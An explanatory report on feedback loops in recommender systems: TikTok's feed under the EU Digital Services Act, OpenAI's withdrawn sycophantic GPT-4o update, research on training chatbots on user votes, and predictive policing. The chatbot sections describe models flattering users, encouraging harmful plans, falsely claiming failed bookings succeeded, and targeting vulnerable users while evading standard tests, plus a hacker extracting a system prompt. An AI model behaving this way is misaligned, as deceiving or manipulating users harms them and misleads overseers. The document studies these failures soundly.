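In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University tested two ways users can steer the feed. They ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones. They repeated the experiment five times for each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), and each run had three phases of 200 videos.

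In the opening phase an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through the For You feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. A language model classified each video as on or off the topic.

The researchers then copied the account. They recorded the data the app had sent to TikTok about the videos in the feed and resent it on behalf of new accounts, which TikTok then treated as if they had watched those videos. This gave them several accounts with the same feed history, so any later difference between the feeds had to come from what each account did next or from chance. Some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "not interested".

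In the last phase, half of the copies resumed watching videos on the topic, while the others continued to reject them. Kaplan and colleagues recorded a "relapse" if a copy that had resumed watching received significantly more of these videos than its counterpart.

| Result | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos on the topic, out of 200, after the account had shown interest | 89 | 76 | 89 |
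| Videos on the topic, out of 200, for an account that had shown no interest | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Runs in which "not interested" worked significantly better than skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after "not interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In a smaller test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for those that skipped them and 4.75 percent for those that pressed "not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no history.

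So both controls work, at least for an account that uses them consistently. This somewhat supports TikTok and somewhat weakens the Commission's claim that viewing time takes priority, because the button still worked even though these accounts watched every video before rejecting it. But few people would press a button on every unwanted video, particularly when TikTok has placed that button in the "share" menu or behind a long press. The Commission also studied different themes, and officials said that the button stops working after a while, which a test of 200 videos might not detect.

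The relapses are harder to interpret. People change their minds, and most users would want the feed to respond when they start watching cookery again. But the same response makes a lapse more dangerous for someone trying to give up betting. Betting returned less often than the other topics, but five runs are too few to show that TikTok treats it differently.

The accounts were also simpler than people. They had only one interest, so they never found a new subject to replace the one they rejected, and they never liked a video or followed anyone. Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would see effects of the same size.

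*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes tests by Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, involving the kind of content at issue in the Commission's case. In less than an hour, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some with suicidal thoughts. Kaplan and colleagues' tests show how an account might get out of such a rabbit hole, but neither set of tests can show how many real users are in one.

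### A hazard analysis of the feed

TikTok could have organised its assessment around a state that the feed must never be in and looked for every way the feed could get there. Safety engineers do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in their handbook. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, maps who controls what, lists the control actions that would be unsafe and works out how each could happen. The example below applies STPA to a feed like TikTok's, with invented numbers.

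The loss is serious harm to a user's mental health. Dobbe quotes Leveson's definition of a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Here the hazard is a feed that shows someone many videos on distressing themes in close succession. The worst-case conditions might be that the user is 14, already depressed and awake alone at 2 a.m. TikTok controls the feed but not those conditions, so the analysis concentrates on the feed.

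The analyst turns the hazard into a constraint, for example that no 30 consecutive recommendations may include more than three videos on distressing themes. A limit on the average share of such videos would be a poor substitute because it ignores clustering. If 20 of a user's 200 videos are about sadness, the share is 10 percent whether they appear as every tenth video, which just meets the constraint, or all in a row, which badly violates it.

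In the control structure, the recommender chooses the videos and receives viewing time, likes and presses of "not interested" as feedback. The ranking and safety teams set the weights of these signals and the limits on repetition, based on usage figures, tests and complaints. Managers set the teams' goals. The Commission supervises the company through risk assessments, audits and its own tests. The user is also a controller, but can act only on videos that have already appeared.

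A person who is fascinated by a video and one who is too upset to look away may both watch it to the end, and TikTok's recommender receives the same signal from both. This is a weakness in the feedback because, in control theory terms, the recommender cannot observe the state that matters, which is the viewer's reaction.

The analyst then takes each control action and considers the ways in which it could be unsafe. For dispersion, which here means replacing the next distressing video with something else, the result might look like this:

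| Type of error | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action omitted | The recommender lets a run of distressing videos continue | The software misses new slang or a less common language, or the user is in a control group | Test accounts in every EU language, and a basic limit that applies to everyone, even in experiments |
| Wrong action | The recommender replaces weight-loss videos with videos about loneliness | Each theme has its own limit | One limit for all distressing themes together |
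| Action too late | Dispersion starts only after 40 such videos | The system updates its count once a day | A new count after every video |
| Action stopped too soon | Dispersion ends when the user refreshes the feed or reopens the app | The count goes back to zero | A count that carries over between sessions |

Dispersion can also continue too long. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may want videos by others in recovery, and a crude limit would hide those too. The analyst would list this as a second loss, in line with the Act's requirement that companies consider how their safeguards affect fundamental rights.

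The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, which would remove a misleading one, but a user who presses "like" on sad videos would still receive more of them. It also wants a limit on what the feed may show. This would apply whatever signals the recommender uses, but it works only if software can recognise the themes. The two measures have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. TikTok would also have to monitor users for several weeks afterwards, because the recommender learns from how they respond to the replacement videos, as it apparently did from their responses to the sleep reminders.

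An assessment like this would report how many users' feeds exceed the limit, with and without dispersion, by age group and language. Regulators could compare the figures from year to year. STPA does not supply the limit, so psychologists would have to justify one. A limit of three in 30 might be too strict for most adults and too loose for a child in crisis.

### How well the regime has worked so far

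The published assessments are weak on feed design, the subject of the TikTok case. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compares Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. It reports that both companies had studied internally how recommenders, notifications and similar features contribute to prolonged use and to risks for minors. Their public assessments deal mainly with harmful content and give little evidence about design or about whether design changes help. The lawsuit documents are a selective sample, since lawyers look for those that help their side, but they are enough to show that the companies knew more than they published.

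Risk assessments show little sign of improving with practice. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, compared the first two rounds of assessments on elections and public debate and found no substantive progress in how companies understood or dealt with those risks. Mental health is a different subject, but the same rules apply to both.

Regulators have not made up for this in their own publications. In November 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, published their first overview of systemic risks. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* reports that the regulators described the overview as only a recap of what companies and outside groups had said in public. The article warns readers not to accept that description uncritically and calls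 the overview "inherently political". *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board should examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on research by academics and civil society.

The annual audit should catch poor assessments earlier, but its value is uncertain. Each company hires and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The main evidence the Commission listed for its February findings included TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and interviews with experts, but no audit report. An auditor also needs a standard to check against. If a company has never said how much repetition it tolerates, the auditor can confirm that the feed disperses similar videos, but not that it disperses them enough.

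The cases are slow. More than two and a half years passed between the opening of the TikTok proceedings and the preliminary finding on rabbit holes. Officials told Martin that they had spent that time building tools to investigate platforms, so later cases may go faster. One part of the TikTok case ended in December 2025, when TikTok accepted binding commitments on advertising transparency. That month the Commission also issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The fine concerned transparency rather than risk assessment. Transparency breaches are easier to prove, because a regulator can see whether a database of advertisements is complete but has to argue about whether a safeguard is effective.

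Researchers have had limited benefit from Article 40 so far. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) reports that the detailed rules for non-public data arrived only in July 2025. Researchers have therefore had little time to finish studies. Access to public data has also been disputed. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to it, and X's fine was partly for the same kind of failure. Kaplan and colleagues worked without TikTok's help by intercepting the traffic between the app and the company's servers.

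Giving researchers a right to access platform data would be a clear improvement on access by invitation. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that Meta did not disclose temporary changes to its algorithm during a study with academics around the 2020 US election, so the platform may have looked better at curbing misinformation than it normally was. Vetted researchers could also study the sequences of videos that real teenagers receive, which automated accounts cannot capture.

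### Objections to the regime

Companies and their lawyers doubt that the Commission may legally go as far as it wants to. The law firm Slaughter and May, writing about the February findings, asks whether a regulator can legitimately force a platform to redesign itself when this might destroy the platform's value to creators and advertisers, and what the regulator would have to prove first. The answer seems to depend on the allegation. To show that TikTok's assessment was inadequate, the Commission need not prove that the feed made anyone ill. It would need to prove more to order TikTok to give up viewing time, because the Act requires measures to be proportionate and TikTok could argue that stronger dispersion would be enough. The Commission has published little of its evidence on that point.

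The US government has criticised the EU's measures against technology companies as censorship and has threatened tariffs, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*. EU officials reply, correctly, that the TikTok case is not about removing content. But they also want the feed to show some people less of some lawful videos, and somebody has to decide which themes count as distressing. The censorship objection is strongest against dispersion, which depends on what a video is about, and much weaker against dropping viewing time as a ranking signal, which would affect videos about cookery, politics and sadness in the same way.

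Others consider the Act too weak. Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok's addictive harms* (2026) called for urgent enforcement after the February findings. Dittmer, who works for Amnesty, argues that the Commission starts at a disadvantage because it relies on the platforms' own reports and has to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design rules and would require companies to prove that they comply. The rules would include a ban on infinite scroll and autoplay and a requirement that feeds follow users' stated preferences.

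Clear rules would probably shorten cases, but they could go out of date, since a platform can replace its ranking software, as X did, faster than the EU can amend a law. A limit on what the feed may do, like the one in the hazard analysis, would be less likely to go out of date than a ban on a particular signal.

The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would set a stricter rule for children by prohibiting platforms from recommending content to them based solely on engagement signals. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Much of its effect will depend on how regulators interpret "solely", because a platform could ask children one question about their interests and still rank videos mostly by how long they watch.

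## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Explicit feedback from users can mislead a company too, although the European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and less on how long they watch. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

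Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### How the update changed what OpenAI rewarded

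OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. For each update, OpenAI took a model already trained on a large body of text, fine-tuned it on good answers written by people or other models, and then used reinforcement learning. In that last step, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The finished model depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each.

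OpenAI tests many small changes to this process separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, newer data and memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on the votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

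A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put her savings into a candle shop. An honest answer explains the risks, and scores 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer calls the plan brilliant, and scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the primary signal has weight w and approval has the rest, the total is

w × (primary score) + (1 − w) × (approval score)

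Suppose that w starts at 0.7 and that two separate changes to the training each lower it by 0.15.

| Changes made | Weight of primary signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Either one | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. A team that checked only which answer scored higher would see no problem until it combined the changes, even though one change had already cut the honest answer's lead by more than half. Reinforcement learning can then turn the flattering answer's small advantage into a strong habit, because it rewards flattering answers over many prompts.

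OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. There may have been other causes. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt during the episode and again after the rollback. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. He found differences between the two versions that could also have encouraged flattery.

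### Why OpenAI launched it

Before the launch OpenAI put the model through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it examined | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no test for launch measured flattery |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in long, informal use | Some felt it was slightly "off" and worried about its tone, but did not name flattery as the problem |
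| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Flattery was not among the grounds for stopping a launch |
| A/B test | Votes, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | These users seemed to like the new model |

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results from automated tests and A/B tests against the testers' vague unease. It trusted the results, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, likens OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. He thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting these results over people who had used the model.

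That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and a company that held back every update that made its testers uneasy would release very little.

A more basic flaw in the A/B test was that it counted the votes OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so the model was likely to do well whether or not its advice had improved. Facebook had the same problem when it judged fixes to its feed by the interaction count that its staff distrusted. To detect the flattery, OpenAI needed a measure that it had not trained the model to improve, such as whether users still thought a week later that the advice was good.

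OpenAI had the right goal in writing. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that the Model Spec has a section telling the model not to be sycophantic. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made their work part of the launch process.

Critics have also connected the episode with a wider loosening of safeguards. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI launched another model, GPT-4.1, on 14 April before publishing its safety report, and the next day removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before release. The timing is suggestive, but OpenAI's explanation of the failure does not depend on either decision. OpenAI describes an ordinary update that went through its usual checks, none of which measured sycophancy.

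### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and feedback, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
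| Tuesday 29 April | Published a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | Published a detailed one |

OpenAI could quickly reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, though this was less effective than changing the model itself. It regained control much faster than Facebook, which took years to act on some of its staff's warnings. This was partly because the fault in ChatGPT was obvious to anyone who used it.

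ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If only one in 10,000 of them acted on bad advice in the few days before OpenAI withdrew the update, that would be 50,000 people, and restoring the old model could not undo what they had done. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users' votes from those days also reflect what people liked about a flattering model, so the votes could make the next version flattering too unless OpenAI leaves them out of later training.

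A staged release, which extends an update to more users step by step, would have limited the harm. OpenAI went from a small test to everyone within two days. If it had stopped at 1 percent of users for two weeks, about 5 million people a week would have used the new model, easily enough for complaints to appear. But a slower release helps only if somebody reads the complaints, because a team that watched only the votes could have become more confident at every stage.

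### Training models on approval

The link between approval and flattery was known before 2025, although the early evidence was mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chatbot. A preference model predicts which answers people will favour, and this one sometimes scored a flattering answer higher than a truthful one. Optimising answers more strongly for its scores increased some kinds of flattery and reduced others. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) tested an open model, Starling-LM, on 100 poems. Starling-LM gave more positive feedback on 70 percent of the poems when the user claimed to like them, but on only 7 percent when the user claimed to dislike them. The model was already nearly as sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so approval training cannot be the only source of the behaviour.

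*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) directly studied training on votes. The researchers started with a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models simulated users and gave the first model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these votes, collected votes on its new answers, and repeated the process. This is the same loop as in the watch-time example, but with a chatbot instead of a video feed.

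Some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or use violence, and voted for answers that encouraged them. Others asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking failed and they did not see the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful plans and to tell users that the failed bookings had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then changed the setup so that only 2 percent of users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from information about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

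Averages and small samples can miss such behaviour. If a reviewer reads 100 random conversations from a population like this, there is about a 13 percent chance that none of them involves a targeted user. The April update was easier to catch because it flattered everybody. A model that flattered only the most dependent users might have stayed in service much longer.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes, and neither worked well. Adding safety examples, in some runs up to three quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

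These experiments show what training on votes can produce, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers simulated the users and designed them to reward bad answers. In the main test, they also described the susceptible users to the model as gullible or overdependent, although the result held with less blunt descriptions.

Companies may also feel pressure to train for approval because their competitors do. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, compete for an audience by writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message. In the variant shown here, the researchers trained the model on the winning messages and to predict the audience's comments. They then compared it with the untrained model on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories.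 Another language model checked the messages for harmful content.

| Task and model | Share of contests won, above 50% | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
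| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harmful content increased after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Only Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can make small changes look large. The 14 percent rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches is about three more pitches in 1,024. The rise for Qwen's social media posts is larger, from about 17 posts with disinformation to 49.

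Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the model became more persuasive in one task, but the training used only simulated audiences, and the study did not involve chatbot conversations.

### How much flattery do people want?

In experiments, people do not always prefer more flattery. If they did, companies that train on approval would make their models steadily worse.

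Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford study published in Science in March 2026. The researchers gave 11 models about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering AI became more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again.

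Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After stating which way they leaned, some discussed the choice with an ordinary AI, some with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and others decided without help. The ordinary AI gave 63 percent more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the AI, probably because even slanted advice contained useful information. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected the choices to move further apart.

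The more sycophantic version weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than using no AI. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the earlier study compared a flattering AI with one designed to avoid flattery, whereas they added flattery to an ordinary model. People may like roughly as much flattery as current models give and dislike much more or much less. They may also want comfort after a quarrel but information about an investment. If so, competition will not keep making models more sycophantic, but it will not make them frank either. People might also like a flattering model in a short test and then tire of it. OpenAI suggested this when it said that its update had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT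 changes over time.

Findings on current models also differ on whether sycophancy is increasing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no increase over time. But Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models found a growing tendency to agree with users, although invented references had almost disappeared from the newest models. The studies may have measured different behaviors, since a model can offer balanced arguments about an investment and still give in when a user insists on something false.

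The rate of sycophancy also depends on the subject. Willison quotes a 2026 finding by Anthropic that 9 percent of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance contained sycophancy. The share was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. An automatic classifier judged the conversations using Anthropic's own definition of sycophancy, so these percentages are not comparable with the 51 percent in the Reddit test.

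Outside testers often reach a model through its API, the interface that software developers use, while the public uses an app with its own instructions and settings. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested four companies' models both ways with the same 1,000 prompts and found that social sycophancy differed between the two. A good score through the API therefore may not apply to the product that the public uses.

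### Withdrawing a model that people are attached to

GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model, was less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

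When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without advance notice. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular post by someone who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to restore the model for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

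OpenAI went back to offering a model that it had measured as nearly three times as sycophantic as the replacement. Days earlier, it had acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. There was still a reasonable case for restoring it, because some people used it for creative work and needed time to adjust, and suddenly taking away something a distressed person relies on can do harm. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison cites, called the question ethically complicated for this reason.

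The April update had been easy to roll back because the flattering version was only days old and people could return to one they knew. By August, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months. OpenAI still had the technical means to remove it, but removal had become more disruptive as people got used to the model.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February, and explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model, because only paying users had regained the option to use it. If 5 percent of all users were paying, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it.

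Supporters of the model were not satisfied with fifteen days, and a campaign called #keep4o (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. This time the company went ahead with the retirement, although it gave business customers until 3 April to stop using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). The model also remained available through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were making their own substitutes. Most of ChatGPT's safeguards do not apply to a substitute that someone runs at home.

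According to OpenAI, the protests also directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. A model can be warm without being flattering, but people who miss a model that was both may not distinguish between the two traits. A company that responds to their complaints could therefore bring back some of the flattery it had trained away.

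### What became of OpenAI's promises

After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. This is its most important remedy because it addresses the decision that went wrong, but it is also the hardest to check from outside. The GPT-5 system card gives sycophancy scores but no score that would have stopped the release. A promise to block launches is more credible when a company sets the limit before it sees the results, because by the time it sees them it has a finished product and a strong reason to find them acceptable.

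The evidence that OpenAI has introduced new tests is better. By the release of GPT-5, it had added one for sycophancy. In October 2025 it updated the default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and OpenAI reports that the update reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The new evaluations included one for emotional reliance. In August 2026 OpenAI published safety tests even for an incremental update to ChatGPT, including its first dedicated tests for users under 18. This was a clear change from April 2025, when the company did not announce the update in advance because it expected subtle effects.

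Nearly all of these figures come from OpenAI. Georgetown Law (2025) argued that OpenAI's account of its mental health work left parents and policymakers with many open questions. Using a sycophancy score in training also risks a failure similar to the earlier one. If the same automated grader supplies both the reward and the final test, a model can learn to score well while still flattering people in ways the grader does not detect. Human reviewers or a separately designed test would give better evidence.

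Less is publicly known about the opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try models before launch. OpenAI promised it only for some cases. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down, but people who sign up to test a chatbot probably like chatbots more than most people do. The company also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training, but has not shown how much weight it now receives.

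Flattery was still a problem for OpenAI in October 2026, when PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* described the company's efforts to make ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. OpenAI has become more cautious about what its tests can establish. In a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it warned that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers from the conversations used in training, where a model's targeting of a few users is most likely to show. Outsiders cannot do this, because only the company has those conversations.

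## Police patrols directed by crime predictions

A police force discovers some kinds of crime only where it sends officers. If it then uses its own records to decide where to patrol next, it may keep returning to the same streets because it looked there before. Computer scientists have proved that this happens in a simple model, but the evidence from real police forces is limited and mixed.

### How the software chooses where to patrol

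The best-known system came from PredPol, an American company founded in 2012 and renamed Geolitica in 2021. Its software divided a city into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) on each side and estimated a crime rate for each box and shift, using only the type, place and time of past crimes. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

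Here λ(t) is the expected crime rate in a box at time t, μ is the box's usual rate, and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of its past crimes. Each crime raises the rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. If a box usually has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary doubles the expected rate to 0.04. A week later, it is still about 0.03.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes how a large American police force used the results. The software marked the 24 boxes with the highest rates in each district, and officers had instructions to patrol them between calls.

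*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. A resident can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, but officers find drug possession mostly where they patrol. Records of discovered incidents therefore tend to omit crimes in places officers don't patrol, just as a bank's repayment records omit the applicants it rejected. Unlike in performative prediction, the amount of crime can stay the same while the record of it changes.

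### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues model a force with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every day the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the force adds another ball of that colour. The officer's chance of finding a crime equals the district's true crime rate. This assumption is generous because it rules out any bias in how officers work.

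If both districts have the same crime rate, each should get half of the patrols, but the long-run split is random, and its probabilities depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. With ten of each, district B's share settles between 29 and 71 percent in about 95 of 100 cases. The force cannot learn that the districts are alike, because it collects less evidence from the one it visits less.

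Now suppose that the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. District B has 11/21 of the crime, so it should get 52.4 percent of the patrols. If its current share of patrols is x, its share of new records is

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

| B's share of patrols | B's share of new records | B's share of new records after correction | Visits needed to reach this share of patrols |
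|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 0 |
| 60% | 62.3% | 52.4% | 13,400 |
| 80% | 81.5% | 52.4% | 490 million |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% | 3.2 trillion |

B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that this share is certain to approach 100 percent, even though the crime rates are nearly equal.

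The proof applies to the very long run. The last column of the table assumes ten balls of each colour at the start and ignores chance. At one visit a day, B would need about 37 years to reach 60 percent. When the rates are this close, luck in the early draws affects the outcome far more than the steady drift does.

The feedback loop runs faster when the difference in crime between areas is larger. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and let old records gradually disappear from the urn. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending every patrol to the busier area, which should have received 56.7 percent of them based on its share of incidents.

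Reports from residents weaken the loop considerably. If reported and discovered incidents count equally and residents report crime at its true rate, B's long-run share in the 10 and 11 percent example is 53.6 percent, barely more than it should be. For the two Oakland areas, the same formula gives about 60 percent instead of 56.7 percent.

Victims report crime more often in some districts than in others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used only victims' reports. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate. This error would occur even without a feedback loop, and it would give residents of those districts too little protection rather than too much policing.

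### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some discovered incidents. After an officer finds a crime, the force draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball has the other district's colour. A district that gets 90 percent of the patrols therefore loses 90 percent of its discoveries, while the other loses 10 percent. This offsets the extra records that come from extra patrols, so the urn settles at the true ratio of crime. A force could instead keep every record but give less weight to those from districts where patrols were more likely to go, as survey statisticians do with groups they have oversampled.

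The correction changes only the software's input data, so a police force could use it without access to the vendor's code. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions were still noisy but varied around the right value.

To reweight its crime data, the force would have to record which incidents its officers discovered and how likely a patrol was to visit each place, and every place would need some chance of a visit. Ensign and colleagues chose the officer's destination by lottery, but PredPol marked only the highest-ranked boxes. If a box is never marked, reweighting cannot recover the crimes that patrols would have discovered there.

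A force could meet this condition by sending some patrols to boxes chosen at random, much as a short-video platform reserved places in its feed for little-watched videos. An overseer could also check the software's predictions independently by comparing them with what officers found there. However, random patrols take officers away from places where they may be needed and expose residents to police attention that nothing on their street has prompted.

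The correction also assumes that officers find the same proportion of crime wherever they go. If they search more people in one district, they will find more offences per visit, and the corrected data will still make that district look worse. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail in such cases.

### Simulations with real crime records

Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the first well-known test of predictive policing in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's police records of drug crime and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white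 people.

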